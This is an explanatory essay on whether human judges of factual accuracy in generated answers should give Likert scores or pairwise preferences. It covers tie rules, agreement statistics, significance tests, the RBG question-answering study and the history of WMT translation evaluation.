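# Preference ratios or Likert scores: how human judges should measure factual accuracy in generated text

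## How people score and compare generated answers

Long-form question answering is the task of writing a paragraph-length answer to an open question, such as how shampoo works. Researchers ask people to judge the answers because an open question has too many acceptable answers to mark against a key, and automatic measures are a poor substitute. For example, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) found in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* that repeating the question over and over could beat real question-answering systems on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference answer.

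Suppose a team wants to know which of two systems that generate answers, A and B, makes fewer factual errors. It can run both on the same questions and recruit judges, but it must then decide what to show them. Evaluators of generated text have borrowed two kinds of human feedback from psychometrics: ratings, which give a single item a score, and rankings, which put items in order. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes these as the two most common kinds in that field.

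### What the judge sees

A Likert score is a judge's rating of one answer on a short ordered scale. The team might ask "How factually accurate is this answer?" and offer the numbers from 1 (mostly wrong) to 5 (no errors), then average each system's scores across judges and answers. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) that a Likert scale, strictly speaking, runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement with a statement. People who evaluate text use the name more loosely. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) counted 95 human evaluations in papers on automatic summarization from 2017 to 2019; 43 used Likert-type ratings and 14 used comparisons between pairs.

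In a direct comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and says which is better on a stated quality, or that they tie. In *WebGPT*, a paper on an OpenAI model that browses the web before answering, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) asked some of their judges "which answer is more factually accurate?" and told them to use a search engine to check any claim that was not obvious. Under the same instructions, judges who saw only one answer had to rate it very bad, bad, neutral, good or very good, which is a Likert score in words.

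Small changes in wording can change which quality people judge. Krishna and his co-authors asked volunteers which of two answers was more factually correct, and asked separately which was more coherent and which addressed the question better. But when they report some of the results, they label the accuracy question "factually correct + sensical", even though an answer can make sense without being correct.

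Researchers can derive a preference from ratings without asking judges to compare the answers. The judge rates both answers, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred, so 5 against 4 is a preference and 4 against 4 is a tie. Su, Li and colleagues (2022) appear to have done this in *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading*. Their judges scored each answer 1, 2 or 3 and were told to make the scores reflect, as far as possible, which system's answer was better. The paper reports both mean scores and preferences.

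Preferences derived from scores are not interchangeable with direct comparisons. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both for the same pairs of answers, and they differed in 58% of 500 human comparisons. That figure includes pairs where one method produced a tie and the other a winner, and the judges were rating overall quality, with accuracy as one part of it.

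A preference ratio is the share of comparisons in which judges find one system's answer better on a stated quality. Researchers can compute it from direct comparisons or from derived preferences, and its size depends on how they treat ties. On factual correctness, Su and colleagues' judges preferred the new system in 62% of cases and an older one in 4%, and the remaining 34% were ties. If the researcher counts ties separately, the new system's ratio is 62%. Splitting each tie evenly between the systems, as Nakano and colleagues do, raises it to 79%, and excluding ties raises it to 94% (62 out of 66). A preference ratio is therefore hard to interpret without its tie rule.

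In best-worst scaling, a judge sees a small set of items, typically four, and picks the best and the worst. With four items, those two choices settle five of the six possible pairings. An item's score is the percentage of times judges picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst. In claim-level checking, someone splits the answer into single statements and judges mark each one true, false or unsupported, which gives a count of errors.

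### Fluent, relevant, supported and true

Judges need to know what to look for, whether they score answers or compare them. Four qualities matter here, and they are easy to confuse.

Su and colleagues asked for separate scores for fluency, relevance and factual correctness. Fluency is how coherent, readable and free of repetition the text is, relevance is how much of it helps to answer the question, and factual correctness is whether its statements are true. One of their examples shows why they separated the scores. Asked where Cabo de Hornos is, one system placed it at the southern tip of the Cape Horn archipelago, then described it as the largest island in the Pacific, with more than two million inhabitants, although almost nobody lives there. The answer received 3 out of 3 for fluency, 2 for relevance and 1 for correctness.

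These definitions are not standard across the field. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites a survey of 165 papers in which "fluency" covered 15 different criteria. For 65% of the 478 evaluation questions in that survey, the researchers had not published the exact wording they gave their judges. A reader who sees "correctness: 2.4" in a table often cannot find out what question the judges answered.

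An answer is supported to the extent that a given source backs its statements. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test this by asking whether a typical listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source passage and s is the statement. They deliberately leave aside whether s is true, since that also depends on whether the source is reliable. Researchers who study summaries often call much the same thing "factual consistency", with the original article as the source.

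A source can support a false answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that attaches a quotation to each answer. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it replied "wings" and quoted a page giving the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, although their instructions told them not to mark an answer as supported if they happened to know it was false. Their comments suggest they could see that this sort of claim was not literally true.

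The gap was wide on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported, but when raters judged the same answers for truth, using the benchmark's correct and incorrect answers as a reference, only 22.4% passed. The questions are adversarial by design, so the gap may be a different size on ordinary ones. Conversely, a true answer counts as unsupported if its quotation is irrelevant.

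### How to read agreement figures

Researchers usually report how much judges disagree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. But some agreement happens by chance, and this is more common when both judges favor the same verdict overall.

Suppose two judges each mark the same 100 answers as correct or incorrect, and they agree on 82. If each judge marks half the answers correct, they would agree on about 50 by chance. They agreed on 32 more than that, out of a possible 50 more, so their score is 32/50, or 0.64. If each judge instead marks 90 answers correct, they would both say "correct" by chance 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "incorrect" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance alone would then produce 82% agreement, so the score is 0.

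This score is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. If verdicts are split evenly between two options, judges would agree on half the answers by chance, and a kappa of 0.4 means they agree on 70 in 100. Su and colleagues use a common set of labels, in which kappas up to 0.2 are "slight" agreement, from 0.2 to 0.4 "fair" and from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate". The cutoffs between these labels are conventions with no mathematical basis.

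Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, and Fleiss' kappa does the same for larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha is interpreted in the same way but is more flexible. According to *CADS* (2024), a review of research on summarizing dialogue, it works at any level of measurement, including ordered scales. This matters for Likert scores because Fleiss' kappa treats scores of 1 and 2 as the same level of disagreement as scores of 1 and 5, whereas alpha, when set up for an ordered scale, treats the second disagreement as much worse.

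Researchers normally use kappa and alpha here to measure agreement at the answer level, meaning whether judges give the same verdict on a particular answer or pair of answers. Our team wants a conclusion at the system level, about which system is better overall, and for that researchers often use split-half reliability. In the procedure Steen and Markert describe, they randomly divide the judgments into two halves that share neither judges nor documents, as if someone had run the study twice. They calculate each system's average score in each half, correlate the two sets of averages, and repeat this 1,000 times to get a mean correlation.

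Agreement between individual judges and the reliability of their average scores can differ greatly for the same data. When Steen and Markert's judges rated the coherence of summaries on a seven-point scale, alpha was 0.22 and split-half reliability was 0.96. Individual judges often disagreed, but the averages hardly changed from one half to the other because averaging over many judges and documents cancels out much of the individual disagreement.

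A correlation is informative only when there are several systems. With only two, like our team's, it can only be plus or minus one (or undefined, if the systems tie in one half), so the team would do better to count how often the two halves pick the same winner. None of these figures measures whether the judges are right, since judges who share a misconception will also agree with each other.

### Three judges and four questions

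An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. Ana, Ben and Carla each rate the factual correctness of both systems' answers to four questions on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Judge | System | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Ana | B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Ben | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Ben | B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
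| Carla | A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.25 |
| Carla | B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.25 |

System A's mean is 2.92 and system B's is 3.42, a gap of half a point on a five-point scale. The derived preferences come from comparing each judge's two scores for each question. B wins nine of the twelve comparisons, A wins one and two are ties. B's preference ratio is 75%, or 83% with the ties split evenly.

Whatever they are reading, Ana never scores below 4 and Ben never scores above 2, which this literature calls a scale-use difference. Comparing each judge's scores only with that judge's other scores removes the effect of this habit. Kiritchenko and Mohammad call a preference for one part of the scale "scale region bias". Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, measured it by calculating how far two judges' ranges of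 scores overlapped. Identical ranges would have an overlap of 1, while Ana and Ben's have an overlap of 0. The average overlap was 0.67 on one collection of news summaries and 0.88 on another.

The same habit inflates the variance of a system's scores (their average squared distance from the mean). B's variance is 1.74, and 87% of that comes from differences between the three judges' averages, so variance alone is a poor measure of how much the answers themselves differ.

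Agreement also depends on whether we compare the judges' scores or the preferences derived from them. Across all pairs of judges, the scores match exactly in only 2 of 24 cases (Fleiss' kappa = −0.18), while the derived preferences match in 10 of 12 (kappa = 0.59). I chose these numbers to make the contrast stark, and twelve comparisons are far too few to support any conclusion.

Carla prefers B on three of the four questions, but her mean scores for A and B are equal because she scores A three points higher on Q4. The preference ratio counts that three-point difference as one win, the same as each of B's one-point wins. Ana gave both answers to Q4 the top mark, so if she saw a difference between them, she couldn't record it on the scale, though she could have picked a winner in a direct comparison.

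In real evaluations, too, a small difference in mean scores can accompany a large difference in preferences. On factual correctness, Su and colleagues report means of 2.07 for the older system and 2.41 for the new one on a three-point scale, but judges preferred the older system in 4% of comparisons and the new one in 62%.

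## The case for preference ratios

Researchers who favor preference ratios think people are better at comparing things than at measuring them. A judge who grades answers for accuracy has to decide how serious an error must be to lower the score, then apply that standard to every later answer. With preference ratios, the judge only has to decide which of two answers is more accurate.

People who evaluate chatbots and search results have also made this argument. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it for language models that act as judges, on the grounds that absolute scores are "susceptible to subjectivity and scaling inconsistencies". The recommendation to use preference ratios for factual accuracy in particular comes from Su and colleagues.

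### Why a choice might beat a score

Some judges are harsher than others, and some spread their scores more widely. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) criticize Likert scores for these differences in bias and variance. Their method for evaluating chatbots, *ACUTE-EVAL*, shows people two conversations side by side.

Harshness has little effect on the comparison if every judge rates both systems. Ana and Ben, for example, both put system B ahead by 0.75. Harshness matters if different people rate the two systems, because one system may get the harsher judges. The effect of differences in spread is harder to avoid, because a judge who uses the whole scale moves the average more than one who stays between 3 and 4. In a preference ratio, by contrast, each judge has one vote per question.

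Giving everyone the same scale doesn't solve this. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, use a result from economics to show that judges must also agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give them the same scores. Researchers can come close to this agreement in translation by showing judges a correct and an incorrect version, but not in tasks like storytelling, where good outputs vary too much. Factual accuracy may fall in between. Judges can probably agree that an answer without errors deserves the top score, but it is less clear what the worst possible answer looks like.

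A judge's own standard can also drift. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had people rate 180 words and phrases twice, on a nine-point scale from very negative to very positive, with gaps of a few minutes to a few days. In 37% of cases the same person gave the same item a different score the second time, and those scores differed by 1.27 points on average. Longer gaps produced more changes. This supports the complaint that ratings are inconsistent, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated only the ratings, so it doesn't show that choices between items are steadier.

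Averaging Likert scores also assumes that the steps between them are equal, although a judge may see the step from 1 to 2 as the difference between useless and passable and the step from 2 to 3 as a matter of polish. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers that used Likert scales made this assumption, and only one of them justified it. A preference ratio doesn't need the assumption because it uses only which of two answers the judge ranked higher.

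Advocates also argue that choosing is easier than scoring. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), on evaluating dialogue systems, gives the reason that scoring requires a consistent standard and choosing does not. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing and simulated robot systems on human feedback and found that people could give comparisons more easily than scores "in some domains". Their judges watched clips one or two seconds long and typically responded in three to five seconds. Checking two paragraphs for factual errors takes much longer. Krishna and colleagues' volunteers reported spending about two minutes on each pair. A judge who has to look up every claim in both answers has done most of the work before choosing or scoring, so I expect choosing to save less effort when the task is judging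 facts.

If choosing between two texts is easier than scoring each one, judges should agree more often when they choose. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) states that this is true when judges choose which of two documents is more relevant to a search, and cites seven earlier works for the claim, though relevance to a search is not the same as factual accuracy.

The next argument is about sensitivity. As with Ana's two top marks, equal scores can hide a difference that a direct comparison would reveal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that the lost detail can even reverse the result. They imagine a judge who has a precise sense of quality, from 0 to 5, and rounds it up to the next whole number. Here is an invented example with three questions:

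| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, quality as the judge sees it | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| System B, quality as the judge sees it | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.43 |
| System A, score | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| System B, score | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.33 |

The judge thinks A is better on average, but B gets the higher mean score. In a direct comparison, the judge would pick A on two of the three questions. Derived preferences would not help, because they come from the same rounded scores and so give two ties and a win for B. A reversal like this can happen only when the systems are within a point of each other on average, but new systems are often only slightly better than old ones.

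There is some evidence that comparisons pick up differences that scores miss. On one task, Li and colleagues found eight significant differences between chatbots using comparisons and six using Likert scores. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), physicians evaluated answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2 and from other physicians. When they scored answers one at a time, the two sources were generally comparable. When they compared answers in pairs, they preferred Med-PaLM 2 on eight of nine qualities, and judged that it better reflected the medical consensus in 72.9% of cases. But the scores covered 140 questions and the comparisons covered 1,066, so the larger sample could account for much of the difference.

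Finally, the decision is comparative. Our team has to pick A or B, and a researcher with a new system usually wants to show that it beats an old one. A mean accuracy of 2.4 out of 3 means little without another system's score beside it. Researchers can't safely take that second score from another paper because, as Li and colleagues point out, the first systems a judge sees influence later scores. They have to collect new ratings for the old system anyway, so they may as well ask judges which system is better.

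### The study behind the recommendation

Su and colleagues wanted to show that their new system, RBG ("read before generate"), made fewer factual errors than existing ones. Its main competitor was FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder), the strongest of their baselines on automatic measures. Both systems retrieve passages from Wikipedia and write an answer with BART, a language model that is tiny by current standards. RBG adds a component that estimates how likely each retrieved sentence is to contain evidence for the answer. It also adds a round of training in which the model learns to restore missing words using retrieved documents.

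The evaluation still matters because of the advice it produced, although the systems are now of historical interest. Automatic measures barely separated the two. On ROUGE-L, RBG scored 24.72 and FiD scored 24.64. The researchers also checked how often the systems' long answers contained the known short answers to two sets of questions. The systems tied at 43.93% on one set, and RBG led by 23.36% to 22.94% on the other. The claim that RBG was more accurate therefore rested mainly on human judges.

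The researchers took 50 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of queries to the Bing search engine, and assigned three judges to each answer. The 15 judges were all computer science researchers or students who read and spoke English well. They checked every factual statement in an answer against Wikipedia, other web pages and the reference answer, then scored the answer's correctness from 1 to 3. An answer with significantly fewer errors was supposed to get a higher score. The researchers shuffled the answers so that neither system benefited from its position.

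The researchers chose the 50 questions by taking ten from each of five levels of overlap between the reference answer and the retrieved passages. RBG's lead on ROUGE-L grows with that overlap, from 0.08 points on all questions to 1.04 on those with the most overlap. That top group makes up only 7% of the full set, so sampling evenly probably favors RBG slightly.

RBG did better on all three qualities:

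| Quality | FiD, mean score | RBG, mean score | Prefer FiD | Prefer RBG | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 2.62 | 2.70 | 12% | 26% | 62% |
| Relevance | 2.34 | 2.50 | 18% | 48% | 34% |
| Correctness | 2.07 | 2.41 | 4% | 62% | 34% |

Two further comparisons, with 50 questions each, tested what RBG's new parts contributed. On correctness, judges preferred the version with the evidence component by 45% to 25%, and the version with the extra training by 47% to 23%.

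Su and colleagues say in the main text that preferences reduce the effect of judges' inconsistent use of the scale. In the appendix, they add that judges agreed less about correctness and relevance than about fluency, which they attribute to the complicated facts in the answers. They therefore recommend "taking preferred ratio as the core metric for factual-related evaluation", citing Krishna and colleagues and the WebGPT paper as precedents.

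### Where the preferences came from

The preferences in that table appear to be derived from the scores, because scoring is the only task the appendix describes. The two halves are therefore probably not separate measurements that confirm each other.

If so, the mean scores and the preference ratios summarize the same judgments, and we learn little from their agreement. Judges also had to make their scores reflect which answer was better, so the scores were not purely absolute. A judge who thought two answers both deserved a 2 but found one slightly better had a reason to change one of the scores. This may have made the preferences more informative than ordinary derived preferences, but it also means the study has no purely absolute scores to compare them with.

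Other researchers have collected preferences separately from scores. For *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024), doctors compared two answers directly and said which was "more correct and accurate" in light of the current scientific and clinical consensus. *Command A* (2025), a report on a Cohere language model, describes a procedure in which people score each answer from 1 to 5 and then state a preference as a separate step, with ties allowed. The scores could influence the choice, but a judge who gave both answers a 4 can still pick one.

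### What to do with the ties

The tie rule makes a large difference for all three qualities, and most of all for fluency, which had the most ties:

| RBG's preference ratio | Ties kept apart | Ties count as half | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 26% | 57% | 68% |
| Relevance | 48% | 65% | 73% |
| Correctness | 62% | 79% | 94% |

The three percentages differ in how they treat ties. RBG gave the more accurate answer in 62% of all comparisons, and in 94% of those where the judges saw a difference. Counting each tie as half a win gives 79%. This last rule, which *Command A* uses, is convenient when a researcher wants one number that is 50% for equal systems.

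I think a report on factual accuracy should give all three shares (wins, losses and ties) so that readers can apply whichever rule they like. Even then, the preference ratio is the same whether tied answers were both right or both equally wrong.

It isn't clear how much we can learn about the systems from ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied sites where users vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. On these sites, 30–40% of votes are draws. Draws were 37% more likely than average on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, but hardly more likely between models with similar ratings. This suggests some of RBG's ties on correctness came from questions both systems could answer.

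Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties on Chatbot Arena were more common between evenly matched models. Among pairs with many votes, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall, but 21.1% for pairs in which neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. If ties are partly a sign that two systems are close, dropping them exaggerates the winner's lead.

Ties cause a further problem when researchers rank several systems. They often do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into a strength score for each system. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that the model ranks systems poorly when a large share of comparisons end in draws.

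### Could the result be chance?

Fifty questions is a small sample, so we should check whether the differences could be due to chance. A sign test does this using only the number of wins on each side, ignoring ties. It calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. Li and colleagues recommend the same calculation, which they call a binomial test, for comparing chatbots.

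The test should count questions rather than individual judgments, because three judges who read the same pair of answers don't provide independent evidence. The nine percentages that Su and colleagues report are all even numbers, as we would expect if each of the 50 questions produced one verdict. If 62% were instead the share of individual judgments that scored RBG higher, each of those judgments would add at least one point to RBG's lead, and each of the 4% that scored it lower would subtract at most two. RBG's mean would then have to be at least 0.54 higher than FiD's, but it is only 0.34 higher. A majority vote on each question would fit these figures, but this is an inference, and the two further comparisons don't fit the pattern (15% of 50 is 7.5 questions).

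On that reading, RBG won 31 questions on correctness, FiD won 2 and 17 were ties. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 31 to 2 about once in eight million tries. RBG's 24 to 9 lead on relevance is also unlikely to be chance (p = 0.014). On fluency the split was 13 to 6, and a fair coin would produce one at least that uneven 17% of the time. The study therefore gives strong evidence that these judges found RBG more accurate on questions like these, but not that they found it more fluent.

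The tie rule also affects how readers interpret this result. A reader who saw only "preferred in 62% of cases" might assume that FiD won the other 38%. That split would be 31 questions to 19, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.12).

A weak result on fluency doesn't show that the systems are equally fluent. Lee gives a rule of thumb for how many decisive judgments a comparison needs:

n ≈ 2.63 / d²

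Here d is the winner's share of decisive judgments minus one half, and n is the number of decisive judgments needed for a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. RBG won 68% of the decisive questions on fluency, so d is 0.18 and n is about 78. Since 62% of questions ended in ties, the researchers would have needed about 200 questions, four times as many as they had. Smaller leads require many more judgments. A system that wins 56% of decisive judgments needs about 731 of them.

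### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that researchers should report preference ratios as their main measure of factual accuracy depends on six premises. Su and colleagues tested only the first.

1. Judges agree less about factual correctness than about fluency. *Tested.* This held in all three of their comparisons.
2. Judges' different uses of the scale distort the comparison between systems. *Not tested.* The researchers name this problem but do not measure it. Their judges also seem to have scored both answers to a question, in which case differences in harshness would cancel out.
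3. Judges are more consistent when they choose than when they score. *Not tested.* Every judge gave scores, and the agreement figures cover only preferences, so there is nothing to compare them with.
4. A choice reveals differences that a scale hides. *Not tested.* If the preferences are derived, a judge could express one only as a difference of at least a point on a three-point scale.
5. The answers judges prefer for their correctness do contain fewer errors. *Not tested.* The judges looked facts up, which makes this plausible, but the researchers report no separate count of errors.
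6. What matters is which system wins more often. *Not something this experiment could test*, because it depends on what the evaluation is for. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that people may reasonably reject a system that wins most comparisons if it occasionally fails catastrophically. For a system that answers questions about drug doses, one dangerous error could outweigh many small wins.

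## The case for absolute scores

If judges find system B more accurate than system A in 70% of comparisons, a team knows which one to pick but not whether B is accurate enough to use. People who favor absolute scores think evaluators should try to measure how good each answer is, even if they measure it badly. Krishna and colleagues, who used comparisons, admit that comparisons give no absolute measure.

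### What a preference ratio leaves out

Suppose system A makes one factual error in every answer, B makes two, C makes ten and D makes eleven. A careful judge will always prefer A to B and C to D, so both preference ratios are 100%. But A makes half as many errors as B, whereas C makes only 9% fewer than D, and nobody should rely on either C or D. The ratio for C would still be 100% if D made fifty errors per answer.

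The ratio also depends on the opponent. A scores 100% against B and 0% against a system that makes no errors, though A's answers are the same in both cases. Researchers who want a high ratio can therefore choose a weak opponent. Two papers that both report 62% may describe systems of very different accuracy.

With three or more systems, preference ratios can even go round in a circle. Here are the errors that three invented systems make on three questions:

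| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Mean errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System E | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| System F | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| System G | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

System E beats system F on two of three questions, F beats G on two of three, and G beats E on two of three. A paper that compared only E and F would report that E was more accurate, with a preference ratio of 67%, although all three systems make the same number of errors.

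Comparing a new system with one from last year is awkward too, because someone has to obtain the old system's answers and show them to judges again. This is sometimes impossible. When researchers at Tsinghua University wanted to compare their web-searching system with OpenAI's WebGPT, they could not run WebGPT because OpenAI had not released it. They had to use the 272 questions whose answers OpenAI had posted on a demonstration site.

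### Two evaluations that used scores

*HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford evaluation of how well language models follow instructions, makes the argument about level most plainly. At the time, GPT-4 had a rating of 1162 on Chatbot Arena, which calculates ratings from users' votes between pairs of answers. The rating placed GPT-4 above weaker models but did not show whether it made things up 1% of the time or 50%.

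Zhang and colleagues asked people and two language models to rate each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness, but not on factual accuracy. Their scores therefore don't measure how often GPT-4 made things up, which was their own example of what a relative rating fails to show.

The scores did show how good the models were in absolute terms. All the evaluators rated many models close to perfect on understandability, and the models did worst on helpfulness and conciseness. Preference ratios could look the same whether every model is excellent on a quality or every model is mediocre.

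But the level of the scores depended on who was judging. The language models gave lower scores than people did for conciseness and higher scores for understandability. On single responses, the correlations between evaluators ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 with all five criteria combined. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores within each of seven sets of instructions, GPT-4's ratings correlated with those of the two groups of human judges at 0.85 and 0.90. Even a perfect correlation would not show that two judges agreed on the level, because one could score every response a point lower than the other. The test for recruiting judges would not have caught this difference, since it counted any rating within one point of the researchers' own as correct.

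The Tsinghua team rated factual accuracy in *WebGLM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Fifteen judges, educated to master's level, scored answers from 0 to 3 on fluency, correctness and citation accuracy. The scale had four levels so that judges could not choose a midpoint. "Correctness" meant how well an answer dealt with the question, with deductions for factual inconsistency. Judges rated truthfulness, the measure closest to factual correctness, separately as yes or no. In another set of judgments, on 200 of the same questions, evaluators ranked the systems' answers and a human-written answer by overall quality, which gave each system a win rate against the human-written answers.

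| System | Answers judged truthful | Correctness (0–3) | Win rate against human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGLM (10B) | 99.8% | 2.81 | 43% |
| WebGPT (175B) | 97.5% | 2.89 | 45% |
| Perplexity.ai | 97.5% | 2.32 | 21% |
| WebGPT (13B) | 87.2% | 2.10 | 18% |

Perplexity.ai and the smaller WebGPT have similar win rates, 21% and 18%. But judges found 2.5% of Perplexity's answers untruthful and 12.8% of the smaller WebGPT's, about five times as many. The evaluators were ranking overall quality, so this is not a fair test of a preference ratio for accuracy, but a reader who saw only the win rates would miss the difference in truthfulness.

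An average of yes-or-no ratings is also easy to interpret, because it is the share of answers that passed. But an answer with one false statement gets the same rating as an answer with ten.

Liu and colleagues' scores, like Su and colleagues', were not completely absolute. Judges saw every system's answer to a question in one table, so that they could compare the answers and apply the same standard to each.

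### Twenty years of judging translations

WMT, an annual machine translation competition that began as a workshop in 2006, provides the longest record of researchers choosing between rankings and scores. Its judges mostly assess whether a translation conveys the meaning of the original. This is closer to checking whether a text is supported by its source than whether it is true, since a faithful translation of a false sentence is also false.

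WMT first had judges score translations for adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency. Each year from 2007 to 2016, it had judges rank translations of the same sentence, according to a timeline in the organizers' slides, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016). Early studies had found that judges agreed more about rankings than about scores on a five-point scale.

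At the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation, judges ranked up to five translations at a time, with ties allowed. The organizers split each ranking into pairs, which gave them 569,287 comparisons, and used TrueSkill, a rating method designed for games, to rank the translation systems. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*, acknowledge that such comparisons "cannot be used to infer their absolute quality" and that splitting rankings into pairs discards the size of the differences.

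That year Bojar and colleagues also tried a method called direct assessment. A judge saw a machine translation beside a human one and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well the machine translation expressed the human one's meaning. The researchers wanted to measure absolute quality and to remove an unfairness organizers had noticed in 2011, when systems gained or lost depending on how good the translations they were compared with were.

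The judges were crowd workers, many of them unreliable. The organizers hid deliberately damaged translations among the real ones and excluded anyone who did not consistently give the damaged ones lower scores, which left only 49% of the adequacy ratings. The organizers then standardized each worker's scores by subtracting that worker's average and dividing by the spread. Standardizing corrects for harsh judges, but it also removes much of the information about how good the translations were overall. If every translation had been scored ten points higher, the standardized scores would have been the same.

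Direct assessment became WMT's official method in 2017. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, write that WMT kept it because it separated systems reliably for the amount of work involved. WMT's switch is therefore evidence that scores can work well in a large evaluation, but the organizers did not choose them only because they were absolute.

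By 2024, judges were also marking errors, as Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues describe in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. In error span annotation, a judge highlights each mistake, labels it minor or major, and then scores the passage from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, expect this to make the score more robust, because the judge has just looked at the errors. For two of their language pairs, judges also sorted the errors into categories, and a formula calculated the score from the number and severity of errors. But the errors marked depend on the judge. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* reports that WMT's judges marked only 21% of the errors that highly skilled translators found in a more demanding process.

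In the 2025 results, the best system for translating English into Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, averaged 94.5 out of 100. The best system for translating English into Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, averaged 11.5. A ranking would have hidden this difference, because it would have shown only that each system was the best for its language. Kocmi and colleagues warn against comparing scores directly across languages, since the systems, judges and source texts differ, but stricter judging alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 83 points.

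In 2026 WMT went back to showing judges several translations at once but kept the scores. The method comes from *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026). A judge sees up to four translations of the same document side by side, marks the errors in each and gives each a score from 0% to 100%. WMT (2026) announced the move to contrastive evaluation as one of the year's largest changes. According to *In the Blind* (2026), which recalculated figures from the published data, judges marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems.

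"Dynamic" means that the organizers planned to sample weaker systems less and less as results came in, as WMT (2026) explained in a notice for a related task. This would make simple preference ratios unfair, because a strong system would face mostly strong opponents. Zouhar and colleagues argue that researchers can just average scores instead. They found that a translation's score dropped by about half a point on average when a stronger translation was on the screen. This effect is small, and showing translations in random combinations spreads it evenly. But some neighboring systems in their ranking were less than a point apart, and dynamic sampling makes the combinations less random.

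Their results also show how much a score can change for reasons unrelated to the system. English-to-Japanese translations from nine machines and one human all scored between 5 and 11 points higher when judges saw two translations at a time than when they saw one. The weakest system rose from 58.0 to 68.7. Different judges may have handled the same document in the two arrangements, which could account for part of the change. Either way, a researcher who compared an older score from the first arrangement, one translation at a time, with a newer score from the second might report progress where there was none. The ranking of the systems changed much less than their scores.

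### When the steps are unequal

The main objection to Likert scores, raised by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, is that averaging them treats the steps of the scale as equal. If the steps are unequal, the average can put two systems in the wrong order. Standardizing the scores doesn't help, because it stretches or shrinks the whole scale and leaves the steps just as uneven.

Suppose a score of 3 means an answer has no errors, 2 means it has a slip that would not mislead anyone about the main point, and 1 means it gets the main point wrong. A reader might value these scores at 1, 0.9 and 0. System X always gets a 2. System Y gets a 3 on 60% of questions and a 1 on the other 40%.

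| | System X | System Y | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 2.0 | 2.2 | Y |
| Preference ratio | 40% | 60% | Y |
| Mean value to the reader | 0.9 | 0.6 | X |

The mean score and the preference ratio both favor Y, even though Y misleads the reader on two questions in five. Direct comparisons would give the same result as derived preferences, since a judge would pick Y whenever it was free of errors and X whenever Y was wrong. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust averages of Likert scores, but not to replace them with preference ratios.

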